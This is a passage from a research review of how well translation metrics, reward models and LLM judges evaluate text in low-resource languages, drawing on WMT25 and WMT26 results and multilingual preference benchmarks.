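| YiSi-1, compares word meanings | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF, compares character sequences | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
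| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

GPT-4.1 was the best evaluator at ranking systems, but on single translations it did worse than chrF, a 2015 formula that uses no knowledge of any language. It also did slightly worse than a baseline given only the translation, without the source (0.494).

An evaluator that does barely better than chance on single translations can still rank systems reliably, because its errors can cancel over many segments. Suppose that every translation from system A is 2 points better than the matching one from system B, and that the evaluator's error in estimating this difference has a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single pair, it will pick the better translation 54% of the time. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error over 400 pairs falls to 20/√400, or 1 point, and the evaluator will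 pick the better system 98% of the time.

Training compares the reward scores of single answers to the same prompt, so errors in those scores don't average out as they do in system-level results. WMT's segment-level measure makes the same kind of comparison, so a developer who chooses a reward by its system-level result instead could easily choose the wrong one.

At the segment level, though, an evaluator that always picks a winner at random would score less than 0.5, because it gets every tie wrong. If people rate a share t of the pairs as ties, it scores (1 − t)/2, while an evaluator that calls every pair a tie scores t. We can estimate t from a baseline that predicts quality from the source text alone. It gives all translations of a text the same score, so it is right only when the human scores are tied. Its average was 0.193, so random guessing would score about 0.40. GPT-4.1's 0.489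 is better than that, but not by much.

Claude 4 scored below random guessing, even though its system-level result shows that its scores are informative. This is probably because it gave many translations identical scores. The organisers' threshold can turn small differences into ties, but it can't break a tie between two scores of 85. GEMBA-v2 fits this explanation. It uses a smaller model than GPT-4.1 but scores each segment ten times and combines the results, which gives finer and steadier scores. The way the organisers asked for scores therefore partly explains the weak results of LLMs on single translations. In training, a tie does less harm than a wrong preference because it gives the model no reason to favour either answer.

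Even at the system level, a small lead in average score is weak evidence that one system is better. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that human ratings would show a significant difference. The required gap was 6.1 points with GPT-4.1 scores and 2.8 with chrF scores. These estimates come from 14 language pairs pooled together, so they are only a rough guide for any one language.

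### Why string matching did so well

The success of chrF surprised the organisers, since trained metrics had clearly outperformed string matching in recent years. They checked whether their system-level measure was responsible by simply counting how often each evaluator picked the better system, and the results hardly changed. They suggested other possible causes, including difficult texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages and translation quality.

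Some of the translation systems had also been developed using the same evaluators that scored them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use QE to choose among several candidate translations. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems likely to have been tuned in this way, the system-level result of COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and that of MetricX-25-QE from 0.681 to 0.747, while those of chrF and GPT-4.1 changed by no more than 0.01. So tuning explains a good part of the gap, but chrF still scored higher than both trained metrics, at 0.786.

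chrF also had the advantage of a human translation to compare with. A developer without reference translations can't use it, so its result is best treated as a minimum that a more expensive evaluator should beat.

### Results for individual languages

Averages over 14 language pairs hide what happens in the languages where transfer matters. The segment-level results for five target languages, all translated from English, show more. The last column is the source-only baseline, which equals the share of tied pairs:

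| Target language | chrF | MetricX-25-QE | COMETKiwi | GPT-4.1 | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.550 | 0.541 | 0.497 | 0.469 | 0.121 |
| Estonian | 0.591 | 0.589 | 0.542 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Icelandic | 0.730 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.660 | 0.131 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.468 | 0.563 | 0.141 |
| Maasai | no reference | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.54 | 0.493 |

(The Maasai figures for MetricX-25-QE and GPT-4.1 are calculated from their averages over Maasai and Italian.)

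The gap between a trained metric and chrF within one language is a better guide to transfer than raw accuracy, which is misleading to compare across languages. GPT-4.1 was more accurate in Bhojpuri than in Czech, but only because the Bhojpuri translations differed more in quality. MetricX-25-QE was about level with chrF in Czech and Estonian, which had training ratings from earlier years of WMT, but 10 points behind it in Bhojpuri. COMETKiwi was 5 points behind chrF in Czech and Estonian and 20 behind in Bhojpuri. We would expect these wider gaps in Bhojpuri if much of the trained metrics' skill failed to transfer. However, some of the Bhojpuri outputs were in the wrong language, which chrF catches easily because it compares them with a reference, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with fine judgments of quality.

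In Maasai, MetricX-25-QE and COMETKiwi both scored 0.489, no better than calling every pair a tie, even though that score is close to COMETKiwi's in Czech. GPT-4.1 did a little better. At the system level, COMETKiwi scored 0.422 in Maasai, and GPT-4.1's averages imply a score of about 0.61, far below its 0.93 in Icelandic.

We can't attribute all of this to the evaluators, because the Maasai annotators agreed so little on scores that even a perfect evaluator would have appeared to perform poorly. The Maasai results don't prove that transfer failed, but they give no reason to trust these evaluators on Maasai.

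### African languages in SSA-MTE

The SSA-MTE challenge set gives clearer evidence because its annotators agreed more closely and its translations varied more. It has about 12,800 human ratings of how well translations keep the meaning, for 11 language pairs that each combine a sub-Saharan African language with English, French or Portuguese. The translations came from six commercial and open-source systems. Teams at WMT25 ran their evaluators on this set, and its creators compared the evaluators' scores with the human ratings.

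Lavie and colleagues report that most evaluators had a Spearman correlation with the human ratings below 0.4, the level the set's creators regard as moderate. Spearman's correlation compares the order of two sets of scores and ignores their size. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.4 means the evaluator puts two randomly chosen translations in the right order about 64% of the time. For translations from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a Bantu language of northern Mozambique, correlations fell to around 0.1, which means the right order about 53% of the time. An evaluator with a correlation this low is close to useless for any purpose that depends on single outputs.

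Annotator disagreement explains only part of this, since even in Hausa the estimated ceiling for a perfect evaluator was 0.64.

MetricX-25, the best of the trained QE entries, did about as well as chrF, which counts matching characters. MetricX-25 had no clear advantage despite its size, its training on years of WMT ratings, and the many languages its base model supports. Official support for a language is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator can judge text in it.

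### What changed at WMT26

A year later, several developers argue that the best LLMs have overtaken trained metrics on single translations too. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere tested this in *North Small Translate* on 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. They compared evaluators' scores with human ratings from their own annotators, using a segment-level accuracy measure like that of WMT25. GPT-5.4, prompted to score fluency and meaning separately, reached 51.0%, compared with 44.9% for the trained metric xCOMET-XL and 43.7% for spBLEU, another string-matching formula.

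They present this as confirming the WMT25 findings, which it does only at the system level. At the segment level, their result reverses WMT25's, where string matching did better than the LLMs. The reversal is fairly convincing because the type of measure stayed the same and there were many ratings, but they don't name the ten languages. When they used an LLM judge as the reward in training, translation got worse in a few low-resource languages, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages.

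The official WMT26 results point the same way. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces part of them from the WMT26 findings:

| Evaluator | Reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
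| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, built on Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The two newest LLMs lead clearly when judging single translations and narrowly when comparing systems, without using references. *Hy-MT3* concludes that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics, but Llama 3.3 70B did worse than both chrF and COMET-22 on single translations. The advantage belongs to frontier models, and a developer who can run only an older open model may not get it. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters beat neural metrics and fine-tuned models, but that result is for comparing systems, where LLMs were already strong in 2025.

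The rise from 2025 can't be attributed to better models alone, because WMT changed its methods at the same time. The new segment-level measure correlates the differences between an evaluator's scores for pairs of translations with the differences between the human scores. It probably penalizes an LLM less for giving two translations the same score than the 2025 measure, which counted every such tie as an error unless people had also tied the pair. Human annotators also began judging several translations of a text at once, which tends to make their preferences more consistent and so raises the level of agreement any evaluator can reach. According to WMT (2026), the references were either corrected machine translations or generated and selected automatically, while professionals translated most of the 2025 references from scratch. This could have helped or hurt chrF, depending on which systems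 produced the drafts.

The trained metrics in the table are also old. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi date from 2022 and xCOMET from 2023, and the table omits MetricX. The table still supports the claim that frontier LLMs now beat the trained metrics many developers still use. It is less certain that they would beat a new metric trained on the latest ratings, particularly in a language those ratings cover.

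The table provides very little evidence about low-resource languages. It averages over eight language pairs, and only English to Northern Sámi involves a language that is both very small and new to WMT. The others have targets such as German, Japanese and Indonesian. If GPT-5.6 Sol had scored zero in Northern Sámi and 0.84 on each of the other seven pairs, its average would still be 0.735. None of the 21 pairs in the full task includes a sub-Saharan African language, so the SSA-MTE results are still the best evidence for those languages, though only for the evaluators that took part in 2025.

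As the 2025 results showed, LLMs are still the best at ranking systems, and COMETKiwi is still weak at judging difficult texts without a reference. The claim that string matching beats the best LLMs on single translations is out of date for the larger languages. In a language like Emakhuwa, neither that claim nor its opposite is reliable without a test.

### Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi

WMT26 also shows how hard it is to build an evaluator for a language when there is no data to test it on. The task added Ladin and Ligurian, which are small Romance languages of northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, which is related to Finnish and spoken in the far north of Scandinavia. Participants had no human ratings for any of the three before the deadline.

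In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried to make up for the lack of test data with artificial data. They took 2,000 segments of Northern Sámi, treated half as free of errors and damaged the other half by adding and deleting words, changing punctuation and inserting bits of the source text. Neither of them speaks the language, and they say the result is nowhere near a real test set. Random damage is much easier to detect than a fluent sentence that means the wrong thing, so an evaluator could do well on such data without understanding Northern Sámi. The data can show that an evaluator fails completely, but not that it is good enough to use.

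They also wanted to know whether the newest LLMs judge these languages better than slightly older ones, but could not find out, so they entered two versions. One used GPT-5.4 throughout, and the other switched to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for these three languages. This problem is common, because developers can't tell from improvements in English to Chinese whether to upgrade the evaluator for Ladin.

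An evaluator's results can look suspicious even without ratings to check them against. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to rank the translation systems in all 21 language pairs. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average rank of 18.4 but came first in Ladin. Human translations made from scratch came 15th in Ladin and 20th in Ligurian. It seems more likely that the evaluator can't read Ladin well and rewarded something else, perhaps a resemblance to Italian. But GPT OSS 120B could also be unusually good at Ladin, and the human translations could have been poor. Kim and colleagues point out that human translations from scratch also did badly in other languages, and suggest that their evaluator may prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the source.

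Only ratings by Ladin speakers could settle this, and a few hundred would be enough to reveal a serious failure. The ratings should compare outputs for the same input, and the developer should report the share of ties and, if there are references, the accuracy of chrF on the same pairs. On 300 pairs without ties, an evaluator that is right 55% of the time has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so it can't be distinguished from chance. One that is right 65% of the time can be, but it would still pick the worse output about a third of the time.

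## Measuring how often reward models and LLM judges pick the better answer

Good results on translations don't show that an evaluator can judge answers to open questions. Researchers usually test reward models and LLM judges on a preference benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They report how often the evaluator picks the better one. Several multilingual benchmarks of this kind exist, but for most low-resource languages there is either no result or one based on fewer than a hundred items.

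### Building and scoring a preference benchmark

Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. A reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. An LLM judge is usually given both answers together and picks one. There are no ties, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy, compared with about 40% on WMT's 2025 segment-level measure.

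LLM judges may favour whichever answer comes first. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two accuracies, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 50%. They measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. For InternVL-3.5, a family of open models, it averaged 16 points in English and 31 points in other languages. Testing a judge outside English in only one order could easily give a misleading result.

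*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) has 4,981 items in 18 languages, divided into five subsets that differ in what makes one answer better than the other. The chat subset uses answers that people had already ranked. For the reasoning subset, a model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem, and each pair contains one that reached the right result and one that didn't. The safety subset pairs a refusal with a harmful answer. Of the other two, one covers rhymes and similar features of a language, and the other covers answers that mix in words from another language. No language appears in all five subsets.

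A cheaper method is to translate an English benchmark. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench's 2,985 English items into 22 other languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations, and the team removed items with several translation errors or content specific to English. This left 2,869 items per language in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The benchmark also includes the translation pairs on which Gehrmann tested COMETKiwi.

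*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise accuracy can hide large shifts in scores between languages. It also describes M-RewardBench as fully translated by professionals, which contradicts Gureja and colleagues' own account. They list the lack of a comparison with human translations as a limitation, so results on M-RewardBench are results on machine-translated text.

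To check that translation had not changed which answer was better, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the answers in a sample of items. The speakers agreed with the original labels 80–87% of the time at first, and 94–98% after the team refined the data. Part of this refinement was discussing disagreements with the speakers, who had often preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, so the first figures better indicate how often people working alone would agree with the labels.

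### Accuracy by language

In M-RewardBench, accuracy falls outside English for every kind of evaluator, but by very different amounts. The average drop was 3 points for LLM judges and more than 8 points for trained reward models. These are the accuracies of one LLM judge (GPT-4 Turbo) and three reward models, in percent:

| Evaluator | Average of 22 languages | French | Portuguese | Hindi | Persian | Hebrew |
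|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 83.5 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| URM, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64.0 |
| BTRM, built on Qwen 2 7B | 70.5 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 70.3 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 66.9 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 57.2 |

A developer going by average accuracy would choose URM over BTRM, but URM is 12 points more accurate in Hindi and 6 points less accurate in Hebrew. Different models are weak in different languages, presumably because they were trained on different text, so we can't predict an evaluator's accuracy in a language from other evaluators' accuracy in it. Tülu's accuracy is 75% in Portuguese and 56% in Hindi, so a "multilingual" average is also an unreliable guide to how well a model does in a particular language.

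All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and M-RewardBench contains no language as poorly resourced as Maasai or even Kazakh. Laskar and colleagues took the same languages and added Bengali and Kazakh. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The judge sees a picture, a question about it and two answers. One part of the benchmark is a translation of VL-RewardBench, an existing English test, with about 1,240 items per language. Four of the 22 judges had these accuracies on it:

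| Judge | English | Bengali | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 81.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 71.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 69.6 | 66.4 | 62.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B (open) | 62.0 | 57.7 | 53.3 |

GPT-5 lost about one point in Kazakh, while the two open models lost 8 or 9, which left InternVL not far above chance. As in translation, the best closed models seem to lose much less accuracy in smaller languages than the open models that many developers can afford to run at scale. But a high price doesn't guarantee accuracy, even in English. Claude 4.5 Haiku, also a closed model, scored 55% in English and 52% in Kazakh.

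The translations, rather than the judges, could be responsible for the drop in Kazakh. Laskar and colleagues translated everything with Gemini 3 Pro, then repeated part of the test with weaker translators. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and to 58.1% with the weakest. Bad translation can therefore lower a judge's accuracy by more than 10 points, which is more than Qwen lost in Kazakh. However, GPT-5 did almost as well on the Kazakh items as on the English ones, so most of the translations must have preserved the difference between the two answers. But a stronger model might also cope better with clumsy Kazakh, so translation quality probably explains some of the gap.

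The translations that most needed checking got the weakest checks. Laskar and colleagues used COMETKiwi and a measure of similarity in meaning to find suspicious translations, which a reviewer then checked by translating them back into English. But COMETKiwi's own accuracy varies by language, and a back-translation can look fine even when the Kazakh is awkward, because translating it into English often smooths out the awkwardness.

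The other part of MM-JudgeBench, about charts, had no human preference labels, so it used labels from GPT-5, and accuracy there means agreement with GPT-5. In a sample of 300 items, at least two of three human annotators agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as GPT-5 would still be marked correct on them. Ten of the 15 open models had their lowest score in Kazakh on this part too.

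### Accuracy by type of question

Overall accuracy also mixes tasks of very different difficulty. In M-RewardBench, the top ten evaluators scored on average about 6 points lower in other languages than in English on chat, hard chat and safety, but only about 2 points lower on reasoning, which consists of maths and programming. That makes sense, because numbers and code look much the same in every language. In MM-JudgeBench, GPT-5 was right on 88% of maths items, 84% of items about claims that the image doesn't support, and 61% of general instructions. The last figure is the most relevant to judging answers to everyday questions.

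A low-resource language can even appear easier to judge than English. On the reasoning items in MM-Eval, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time in Telugu and 78% in English. Son and colleagues think this is because the model that wrote the solutions makes more obvious mistakes in low-resource languages, while its wrong answers in English are persuasive. If so, the higher Telugu score reflects how easy the wrong answers were to spot more than how well GPT-4o judges Telugu. Any developer who builds a test from a weak model's outputs could have the same problem, and the evaluator's accuracy would then drop as the model improved.

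Son and colleagues report that average accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on the linguistics items and 18.4% lower on the safety items. The linguistics figure comes from only one low-resource language, Galician, with 75 items. The items are questions such as which word rhymes with another or which of two lists is in alphabetical order. GPT-4 scored 97% in English, 92% in Galician and only 79% in German. German has plenty of data, so its items may be harder. The word lists differ by language, which makes accuracy hard to compare across languages.

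The safety results cover three low-resource languages, with about 90 items in each. Here are the accuracies for two reward models and an LLM judge:

| Evaluator | English | Galician | Basque | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 87 | 65 | 66 |
| URM, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 78 | 43 | 41 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 52 | 53 | 33 | 38 |

The evaluators did about as well in Galician as in English, probably because Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish. Basque has no known relatives, and Swahili is not related to any of the languages with the most training text. Skywork-Reward was the best of the 12 evaluators overall, but it picked the harmful answer in about a third of the Basque and Swahili items. With so few items, each of those figures has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the drop of 25 points or more from English is too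 large to be chance.

Eight of the 12 evaluators scored below 50% on safety overall, and GPT-3.5 scored 8%. A model that couldn't understand the answers would score around 50%, so these evaluators must have recognised the refusals and marked them down. A judge that rewards helpfulness will do this unless it is instructed to prefer a safe refusal. A very low safety score is therefore a reason to change the rubric before blaming the language. The same tendency makes GPT-4's drop in Basque harder to interpret, because GPT-4 already preferred the harmful answer about half the time in English.

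Differences in fluency could also explain the drop. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language, while the harmful answers were translated with Google Translate, and Son and colleagues found the refusals more fluent. An evaluator could do well just by choosing the more natural text. If GPT-4o-mini writes less natural Basque than Spanish, fluency would be a weaker clue in Basque, and accuracy would fall even if the evaluator recognised harm equally well in both languages.

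A judge's accuracy on one kind of mistake doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. The Self-Taught Evaluator, an open LLM judge, picked the answer without foreign words 98% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o, but was right on only 60% of the linguistics items. The chat subset, which is closest to ordinary use, includes no low-resource languages.

### Reaching the same verdict in two languages

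A judge should give the same answer the same verdict in English and in Telugu, and testing this needs no new preference labels. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five LLMs this way across 25 languages and five tasks, including maths, summarisation and dialogue. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. They treated each language as an annotator, so a kappa of 1 means the verdict never depends on the language.

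Fu and Liu measured how consistently LLM judges decide across languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3. Judgments in European languages tended to agree best with those in English, while on maths questions one judge's kappa between Telugu and English was only 0.002. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Fu and Liu conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable for judging multilingual outputs.

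Those kappas look worse than they are in some tasks, because of how Fu and Liu designed the experiment. They couldn't easily get matching wrong answers in every language, so they showed the judges only correct answers, one at a time. The right verdict was always "correct". On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 gave that verdict 97.7% of the time, yet its kappa was 0.14. Nearly all the verdicts are the same, so chance agreement is very high:

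chance agreement = 0.977² + 0.023² = 0.955

actual agreement = 0.955 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.955) = 0.961

GPT-3.5's verdicts in two randomly chosen languages differed on only about 4% of the answers. The low kappa means that the model's few mistakes were mostly on different answers in different languages.

The same calculation gives a more worrying result for maths. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct solutions, with a kappa of 0.24, which implies that its verdicts differ between an average pair of languages on about 20% of them. That percentage is easier for a developer to use than kappa.

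Even so, a judge that called everything correct would have gotten a perfect score on this test. Fu and Liu suspect that GPT-4o was sometimes less accurate because it was stricter, but their data can't show whether strictness would have helped it catch wrong answers. A developer who repeats the test should include some wrong answers in each language.

Consistency also doesn't make a judge accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both measures for a base judge on six datasets. On MMLU-ProX, a translated set of exam questions, kappa was fairly high at 0.55, but accuracy was 56%. On XStoryCloze, where the task is to choose the right story ending, kappa was 0.24 and accuracy 74%. Gureja and colleagues found something similar with reward benchmarks, where Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B, but Llama's choices changed less from language to language.

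Son and colleagues tested judges' consistency across 122 languages, far more than the other studies. They took human-translated reading-comprehension exercises and made bad versions by mixing passages, questions and answers from different exercises. Anyone who can read the language should easily see the difference. For each language, they calculated the gap between the average scores of the good and bad versions, then divided it by the largest gap in any language. The average of these ratios is their Language Consistency Index. A judge tested in three languages, with gaps of 4 points in English, 3 in Thai and 1 in Amharic, would get (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.67.

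The closed LLM judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6. In lower-resource languages, good exercises tended to get lower scores and bad ones higher scores, which made the two harder to tell apart. Prometheus 2, one of the open judges, explained its scores in ways that suggest it sometimes couldn't read the text. It gave a scrambled Amharic exercise 5 out of 5 and praised its passage about library services, though the passage was about courier companies. Reading a few of a judge's explanations is an easy way to discover this kind of failure, but it requires someone who knows the language.

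### What translated benchmarks leave out

A translated benchmark tests whether an evaluator can follow questions and answers translated from English, but rarely whether it can recognise good writing in the target language. In M-RewardBench, the same translation system produced both answers in each pair, so they tend to be equally natural or equally awkward. A grammatical error in an English answer may well disappear in the Hindi translation, and the errors that models make when they write Hindi themselves never appear.

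Gureja and colleagues also had to remove items that only work in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This was sensible, but it left few items that depend on the form of a language. The linguistics subset of MM-Eval fills part of this gap with rhymes from each language. In a small check, Gureja and colleagues also found examples where native speakers preferred the answer that the English label marked as worse, but M-RewardBench doesn't test for such cases systematically.

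*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that comes closer to real use. Kocmi and colleagues wrote 100 open-ended questions and adapted them to 20 combinations of language, script and country, including Bengali in Bangladesh and Kannada in India. Forty-six of the questions mention the language or country, for example by asking for an idiom. Four LLMs adapted each question, and people reviewed the results and edited them where necessary to make them sound natural. Models then answered in the target language, so their answers contain the mistakes that models actually make in that language.

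Human annotators rated some of these answers, and the organisers gave LLM judges the same instructions as the annotators. The judges gave each answer separate scores from 1 to 7 for following the instruction, sounding natural and being coherent. This part covered ten languages, with 2,256 judging prompts in each. Similar tests covered summaries in 14 languages and translations in 16. No outside team submitted a valid entry, so the organisers ran several well-known LLMs themselves.

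Kocmi and colleagues measured how well the judges' scores correlated with the human ratings and concluded that the reliability of automatic evaluation remains a problem. They published the answers and the ratings, so a developer working in one of these languages can test another judge on them. Because several models answered each question, the developer can also turn the ratings into preference pairs, as Tan and Monz did with translations. Separate results for naturalness would be especially useful, because translated benchmarks measure it poorly.

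Few studies do this kind of work for low-resource languages. Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, searched the November 2025 version of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges or evaluators in the title or abstract. Only 49 of these also used a term such as "low-resource" or "multilingual". After reading those 49, they kept 33, about 5% of the 650, that actually used an LLM to evaluate outputs in such a setting. The shortage is clear, though the true share could be somewhat different, because the search would miss a paper that mentions Yoruba but uses none of those terms, and nobody read the other 601 papers to check whether they were relevant.

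Twenty-three of the 33 papers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, though that language was sometimes English. In one case, researchers built a judge of dialogue for five languages and checked it against human judgments only in English. Eight papers reported no check, and three of those judged outputs in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Ten papers used only GPT models as judges. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and none of the papers covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific.

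Even these counts depend on a broad definition of "low-resource". Doğruöz and colleagues use a 2020 classification of languages by available data, from class 0 to class 5, and treat classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. By that definition, M-RewardBench includes six low-resource languages, among them Arabic, Greek and Indonesian. Laskar and colleagues consider none of its languages low-resource, which is why they added Kazakh. When Doğruöz and colleagues excluded class 3, the number of papers with at least one low-resource language fell from 19 to 13.

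### How many pairs a test needs

Most developers will therefore have to collect their own preference pairs, and the number they need depends on the question. If an evaluator is right on 70% of 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 points. Its true accuracy on such pairs is probably between 64% and 76%, which is clearly better than guessing. By contrast, MM-Eval has 40 chat items in Catalan, and GPT-4's 77.5% on them has a margin of 13 points.

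Choosing between two evaluators takes far more data. Suppose one is right 70% of the time and the other 75%, and that we test them on separate samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 pairs

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Comparing one evaluator's accuracy in two languages on separate sets of items requires the same number of items. Very few low-resource languages have that many, so a claim that an evaluator is 5 points worse in Basque than in Spanish usually can't be tested properly.

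Comparing the two evaluators takes far fewer pairs if both are tested on the same ones. Only pairs on which one is right and the other is wrong help to show which is better. If the better evaluator alone is right on 10% of pairs and the weaker one alone on 5%, about 470 pairs are enough. If those shares are 15% and 10%, the gap is the same but the evaluators disagree more often, so the comparison takes about 780 pairs.

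A developer who tests many languages should also expect a few bad results by chance. If an evaluator were equally accurate in 25 languages, its measured accuracy would still fall outside the 95% margin in about one. It is therefore worth retesting the lowest-scoring language on a leaderboard with new pairs before concluding that the evaluator can't handle it.

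## Checking that a score means the same in every language

Pairwise accuracy compares answers in the same language, so even a perfect result doesn't show whether a score of 4 means the same quality in Hindi as in English. A filter that applies one cut-off to every language depends on scores being comparable across languages.

Suppose an evaluator's scores follow the same normal distribution in two languages, and a developer sets the cut-off at the median, so that half the answers in each language pass. If every score in one language then rises by half a standard deviation, the rankings and pairwise accuracy within that language stay the same, but 69% of its answers pass instead of 50%. The relative difference is larger with stricter cut-offs. A cut-off that accepted 10% of the answers before the shift would accept 22% after it, and one that accepted 2% would accept 6%.

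### The same answers scored in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues looked for such shifts by giving evaluators the same content in 23 languages. They took prompts and their rejected answers from RewardBench and its translated version, M-RewardBench, with 100 answers per language in each of the four categories. Four reward models scored every answer. Four LLM judges, including Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, also rated each answer from 1 to 5, following instructions in the answer's language.

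All eight evaluators gave significantly different average scores to different languages. The LLM judges' average was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. Among the reward models, Greek had the highest average and English the lowest. Languages with less text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, tended to get higher scores. The Spearman correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its average score was −0.81 for the reward models and weaker for the LLM judges.

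"Lower-resource" is only a relative term in this study. The languages with the most generous scores include Hindi and Hebrew, which Zhou and colleagues classify as high-resource and mid-resource respectively. None of the 23 languages is nearly as short of text as Maasai, so we can't assume that the trend continues that far. The trend also has exceptions among the 23. Indonesian is in the same class as Hebrew, but its average score from the reward models was level with that of Chinese and higher only than that of English.

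Evaluators also differ in which languages they score higher. On the safety items, the Skywork reward model built on Gemma 2 scored Korean higher than any other language, while the one built on Llama 3.1 ranked it 18th out of 23. A developer therefore has to measure how scores shift between languages for the evaluator they use.

Translation may have contributed to the shifts by smoothing out some faults in the rejected English answers, which would raise their scores in every other language. But the Italian answers are translations too, so this explains the low English scores better than the gap between Hindi and Italian.

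### Acceptance rates and safety filters

Zhou and colleagues tested how the shifts would affect a filter. They set one cut-off per evaluator and category, at the median score, and counted the answers that passed in each language. For the reward models, the highest and lowest pass rates among the languages differed by 43 percentage points on hard chat, 37 on safety, 34 on ordinary chat and 20 on reasoning.

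Pairwise accuracy was not quite uniformly high, although the paper describes it that way. The reward model URM, for example, was right on only 56% of the Hebrew chat items, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed a problem there. But even where accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

In one of their examples, taken from the safety items, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one prompt, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the assumption in the question, and the worse one agrees with it. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so that answer fell below the cut-off only in English.

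Since the scores are for rejected answers, much of what passes is text that a safety filter should stop. Not all of it is harmful, because some of the prompts only look dangerous and the worse answer to those can be a needless refusal. A real safety filter would also be stricter than the median, which could make the imbalance worse. If the scores are bell-shaped with the same spread in both languages, acceptance rates of 23% for English and 67% for Ukrainian imply a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations. A cut-off that let through 1% of the English answers would then let through about 13% of the Ukrainian ones.

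A shift in scores can also make a filter too strict. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a text is. The service flagged about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. A filter that relied on it would have removed harmless German posts, even though German is one of the languages with the most data.

Two newer judges showed the same pattern as the original eight, with acceptance gaps of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges, but both are smaller models from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest LLMs of late 2026.

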